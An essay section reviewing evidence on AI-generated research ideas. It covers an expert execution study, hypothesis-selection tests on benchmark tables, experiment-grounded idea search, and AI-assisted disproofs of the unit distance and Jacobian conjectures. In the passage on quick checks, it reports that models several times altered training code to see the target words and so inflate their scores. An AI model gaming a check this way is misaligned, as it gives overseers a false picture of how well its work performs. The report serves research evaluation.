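A novelty rating is a guess about something nobody has tried. Carrying out the idea replaces part of that guess with a result but takes time and money, so researchers have seldom done it for more than a few model ideas. Si and colleagues, whose blind comparison favored model ideas over human ones, point out that the teams that built systems for finding new treatments had each tested only one or two ideas in experiments. That is too few to show how often a model's ideas work.

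### Experts carry out the ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier comparison, 19 written by people and 24 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics without learning its source. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

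The table compares these scores, from 1 to 10, with the scores that the same ideas had received as proposals.

| Measure | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, proposal | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

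Scores for the model ideas fell by between one and two points on all four measures. Scores for the human ideas fell by 0.63 points on the overall measure and changed little on the other three. The difference between the model and human changes is significant on every measure.

Human ideas also scored higher on all four measures, but that result is less certain. The lead is significant on everything except novelty when Si and colleagues count every review separately, but it isn't significant on any measure when they count each idea once. The second method is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the model ideas lost their advantage, but it gives only weak evidence that they ended up worse.

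Si and colleagues first checked whether the changes people made while carrying out the ideas explained the result. Claude's proposals often called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and in six projects the researcher replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

They attribute most of the drop to differences in what reviewers can see. A reviewer of a proposal has to assume the method will work. One wrote of a model idea that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could check whether the method beat a simple alternative, and several of the model's methods didn't. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

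Closer scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, though, because the human ideas went through the same reviews and mostly kept their scores. The model ideas must have had more weaknesses that only showed up in practice. This fits the earlier complaint that many of them were vague, and the fact that Claude's ideas were chosen only by how they read.

Part of the drop is probably due to chance. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had an average initial rating of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the model ideas in the blind comparison. The 19 human ideas they carried out had an average of 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the human ideas. If luck in the first ratings caused these differences, a second round of ratings would tend to undo them whatever happened in the laboratory. This could account for up to about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the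 two drops in effectiveness, but almost none of the difference in novelty.

The scores provide little evidence about current models, but the finding that the first ratings predicted the second poorly may be more lasting. The correlations were mostly weak, and the one for the excitement of model ideas was moderately negative.

### Claims with known answers

Testing 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of expert work. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this work by choosing a subject in which somebody had already run every experiment. NAS-Bench-201 is a table of results for every network in a family of small image-recognition networks, in which each of six connections uses one of five operations. HPOBench is a similar table for the settings of a simpler network.

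The models proposed claims about how two design choices interact, for example that a certain operation on one connection helps less when another connection is missing. Of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind on NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true under Yang and Shi's rule, which requires the effect to be at least two percentage points and to be in the same direction on three image collections. Random guesses would therefore be right 11 percent of the time.

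A true claim can still be obvious, so Yang and Shi also asked other language models how likely each claim was and adjusted the answers to match how often such claims are true. Their main score is

excess truth = sum over the claims of (1 if the claim is true, otherwise 0) − (probability that the other models gave it).

A true claim that the other models rated 30 percent likely adds 0.7 to the score, and one they rated 95 percent likely adds 0.05. A false claim that they rated 90 percent likely subtracts 0.9.

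Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.10 when it wrote ten claims about NAS-Bench-201 directly, and 79 percent of them were true. When it instead drafted 30 claims and then kept ten in a separate step, it scored 2.87, and 83 percent were true. It was told to keep claims that it thought at least 55 percent likely but expected other models to doubt. Random picks from the same drafts would have scored 1.32, so most of the gain came from the selection rather than the extra drafting. Yang and Shi had registered the criteria for success before running the test.

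This is some evidence that models can tell which of their own ideas are worth keeping, but it is limited. Only 93 of the 240 claims that Sonnet kept over 24 runs were distinct, and a few of them produced most of the gain. The largest contribution came from avoiding one false claim that Sonnet tended to make when it wrote ten claims directly. Sonnet also didn't seem to follow its instructions. When asked separately, it had rated only 27 percent of the claims it kept as at least 55 percent likely, compared with 45 percent of those it dropped. The same selection rule improved claims from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench. The score measures surprise to other language models, which may differ from surprise to an expert.

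Choosing ideas to please a judge had the opposite effect. Yang and Shi had a program adjust a model's instructions to get the best ratings for novelty and quality from an LLM judge. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 percent, for all three models and on both tables. The adjusted instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. For two of the models, the new claims about NAS-Bench-201 scored higher on excess truth, so the instructions sometimes replaced many safe claims with a few unexpected ones. The program produced only one such set of instructions, and another might give different results. Similarly, in the execution study, proposals that looked good to reviewers lost the most when somebody tried them.

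### Learning from experiments

A model might do better if it could see how its ideas turned out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it on graphics processors and returns the score. They gave models the two tasks of making a small language model learn faster from text and improving the mathematical ability of a 1.5-billion-parameter model through post-training.

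The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. In each round, the model wrote some variations on ideas that had already beaten the starting program and some ideas meant to be completely different. The share of variations grew over time. The table shows the best results.

| Task | Starting program | Best model result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy after post-training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
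| Training time to reach a set level | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from the best student in a Stanford graduate class that was assigned the same task as homework. The gap of 0.6 points is too small to mean much. The 2.1-minute result came from a public competition, and the models were far from matching it.

GPT-5 did significantly better when it searched with feedback from results than when it wrote the same number of ideas without seeing any. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept getting better over the rounds. Sonnet found the best mathematics recipe in an early round by removing parts of the standard training formula and then carefully adjusting the settings. This was useful but had little to do with connecting distant concepts. Opus got its best training time by combining several changes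 to the network, a kind of combination that models propose too often when their ideas aren't tested. Proposing many combinations is a reasonable strategy when experiments can show which ones work.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-30B on the results, rewarding each idea according to how well it worked and giving zero to any idea whose code failed. The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round got no better and the ideas became less varied, as the account of post-training above would predict. Versions of the same two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas for faster training at the start and 119 by the end.

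Training can favor an easy idea over an ambitious one that a scientist would want, because the easy idea earns a higher average reward. For example, if the easy idea runs successfully 95 percent of the time and reaches 45 percent accuracy, while the ambitious one runs 40 percent of the time and reaches 60 percent, their average rewards are about 0.43 and 0.24. The researchers briefly tried penalizing ideas for resembling one another, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds, so we don't know whether a longer attempt would have worked.

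Quick checks also need safeguards. During development, models several times changed the program in ways that let it access the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the scoring code so that this no longer improved the score.

GPT-6 Astra also made good use of results in Yang and Shi's study, where it chose 100 cheap experiments and read the outcomes before proposing its claims. On both tables, it did better with the real outcomes than with the same numbers shuffled. But experiments were not necessarily the best use of a budget. On HPOBench, simply asking for 40 claims did as well for less money, and on NAS-Bench-201 the share of true claims fell from 69 to 50 percent, even as excess truth rose.

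### Matches in later papers

Most research ideas can't be checked against a table of answers or tested by an automatic experiment. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that read papers on 50 machine learning topics in two-month batches, kept running notes, and proposed about three hypotheses after each batch. LLM judges then checked the hypotheses by looking for later papers with a similar problem, method and expected result.

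A later paper matched 5.8 percent of the hypotheses, about the same as the rate of inspiring hypotheses in *DiscoveryRSI*. When the researchers gave a model all the papers at once, the rate was 3.0 percent. They emphasize that 36 of the 50 topics had at least one match, but this is largely because each topic had about 17 hypotheses. If each hypothesis had an independent 5.8 percent chance of a match, about 64 percent of topics would have at least one. No human researchers took the same test, so we don't know how many of a person's ideas would be matched.

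A match also shows only that somebody later worked on something similar. One hypothesis combined four existing ways of making training from human preferences more stable, and a paper 15 months later used much the same methods. The system predicted where the field was heading, which is different from being right about something the field had missed.

Hypotheses prompted by several papers with similar conclusions had a match 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for those prompted by contradictory findings. A more elaborate version of the system produced ideas that an LLM judge considered more original, but it had the lowest match rate of any version, 1.4 percent. Tao and colleagues suggest that such ideas may be ahead of the field rather than mistaken. The test can't distinguish the two, and Swanson's fish oil hypothesis would have failed it in any year when nobody followed it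 up.

### The unit distance problem

In mathematics, a proof can settle whether an idea works, without a trial or a wait for later papers. One example is the problem of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has about 2n. Paul Erdős got more in 1946 by rescaling a grid. On a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbors at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Dividing every coordinate by √65 turns these into unit distances. Larger numbers with the right prime factors give more neighbors, such as 32 for 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17). The number of neighbors grows without limit, but very slowly.

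Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. If the number of pairs is written as n to the power 1 + δ, he expected δ to shrink toward zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this by constructing arrangements in which δ stays above a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The construction starts from the familiar fact that the points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős's method stays within this number system and uses more and more primes. The model instead fixed the primes and moved through an endless series of larger number systems. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build such series, called class field towers, but had not applied them to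 this problem.

The model supplied the key idea for a problem that people chose. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified its argument, and the resulting paper has no human authors. Nine mathematicians from outside the project then simplified the proof and added comments in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

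The result connected two distant fields, geometry and algebraic number theory, but other people had already worked out parts of the connection. Specialists in error-correcting codes and sphere packing had been using class field towers for decades. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using number systems, but avoided systems of growing size because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system gives exactly Erdős's old result under the obvious calculation, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters.

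According to Thomas Bloom, a person looking for the construction would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth pursuing, and know enough about class field towers. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Swanson described the same situation in medicine.

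In this case, a model also recognized the one connection among many that was worth pursuing, the step that models seemed to handle worst when they proposed research ideas. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and reports that it moved quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly in search of a counterexample, then worked out the crucial one methodically. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Unlike someone rating a one-paragraph proposal, the model could test each connection by trying to complete the proof.

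Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard such an idea is to find by how much information an expert would need in hints to complete the proof. One of his hints is "look for a counterexample", which usually carries little information but carries more here because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Another is to try a series of growing number systems while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for the 2010s proof of a related Erdős problem about distances. This measure differs from semantic distance. "Geometry" and "number theory" are about equally far apart in meaning whichever proof connects them, but if he is right, an expert would need less information to connect them in this proof than in the earlier one.

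Gowers was relieved to hear that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, since he could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. But he also expected that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

A later experiment suggests that more than one model could reach the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of a model share notes on failed attempts. Running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system arrived at the same central approach to the same problem after 15 rounds. The developers already knew that the problem had been solved, which is a strong hint, though the model may not have known.

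Wood cautions that the announcement doesn't show how often models claim a proof and are wrong, so one success is little evidence of the success rate. She also points out that the model's paper leaves out references to closely related earlier work. A human author could plead ignorance of that work, she argues, but a model has in some sense read everything. The disguised research proposals discussed above left out such references too.

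### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, a model helped to overturn another old conjecture, this time with a result that anyone can check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a rule never folds or crushes space near any point, another rule of the same kind can always reverse it. Mathematicians test for folding and crushing by calculating a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. A rule that passed this test everywhere but sent two different points to the same place would disprove the conjecture.

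On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted such a rule in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of its three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the second point this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, which matches the third coordinate of (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated July 20. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

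In a post reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. So a person chose this problem too. It is much less clear who had the key idea, or what it was. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the use of Claude.

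The counterexample was probably not found by luck. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that had to cancel for the determinant to be constant. The rule consists of three formulas with at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find one that works.

Mathematicians soon found a reason behind the example, which Tao explains with factoring. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplying the two factors back together is therefore a three-to-one operation. But if you change the factors only slightly, you can still tell which root came from the linear one, so the operation is reversible for small changes. The conjecture ruled out this combination. The remaining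 step is to cut the larger space of factor pairs down to three dimensions so that it still looks like ordinary space, and one choice of cut happens to work. Tao calls this a miracle that he can't fully explain.

We can't tell whether Claude followed a path like this or a very different one, so the Jacobian example is weak evidence about associative creativity, though strong evidence of mathematical ability. People supplied the explanations afterward and built on them. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended the geometric explanation to every higher dimension. Gao credits himself with the main idea and Claude with help on the proofs and the writing.

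Some mathematicians found the answer unsatisfying for that reason. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Mathew said it would be "nice to be able to tell a story" about why the example works. Others could do so within days, but this may be harder with longer arguments. In August, according to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge announced the solution of a famous question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained that the paper was very badly written. A paper that takes experts weeks to read gives slower feedback than a counterexample that takes minutes to check.

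### Two readings of the evidence

One possible explanation for these differing results is that models have good ideas wherever a person or program can check them quickly. The unit distance proof is the best support for this view, because the model made a connection across fields that specialists had missed and then completed the argument. The search for better training recipes supports it too, since the same kind of model that writes vague proposals found real improvements once it could see results. On this reading, model ideas did poorly in the execution study mostly because the model got no feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its proposals without running any experiments, and a current model that could run them would presumably have dropped many of the proposals.

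The other reading is that models are still weak at choosing problems and at judging ideas in fields where the answer takes months or years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that the questions machines generate are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". OpenAI's own announcement says that people choose the problems that matter. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, says the best independent work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some. People had already done the hardest part of the choice by deciding which problems were worth listing.

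The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different kinds of tasks. Nobody asked a model to pick the problem in either mathematical case, so the discoveries aren't evidence that models would pick badly. Buzzard's remark is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and Gowers expects AI to soon become good at asking interesting questions. The execution study is direct evidence about slow research, but it tested one old model on one narrow subject.

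The evidence is mixed on whether easier checking, such as in automated laboratories, would make models' research ideas as good as their mathematics, as it should if feedback is all they lack. The training experiment with Qwen3-30B is a reason for doubt, because the model's ideas were scored during the experiment and it learned to repeat the two that reliably worked. Searches that kept earlier results in view did better, but most stopped improving early. Yang and Shi's selection test points the other way, since Sonnet chose better claims from its own drafts without seeing any results.

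Much of science also can't be checked in this way, however much money is spent. If a model proposed fish oil for Raynaud's today, testing the idea would take at least as long as it did when Swanson proposed it, and someone would first have to agree to run the trial.
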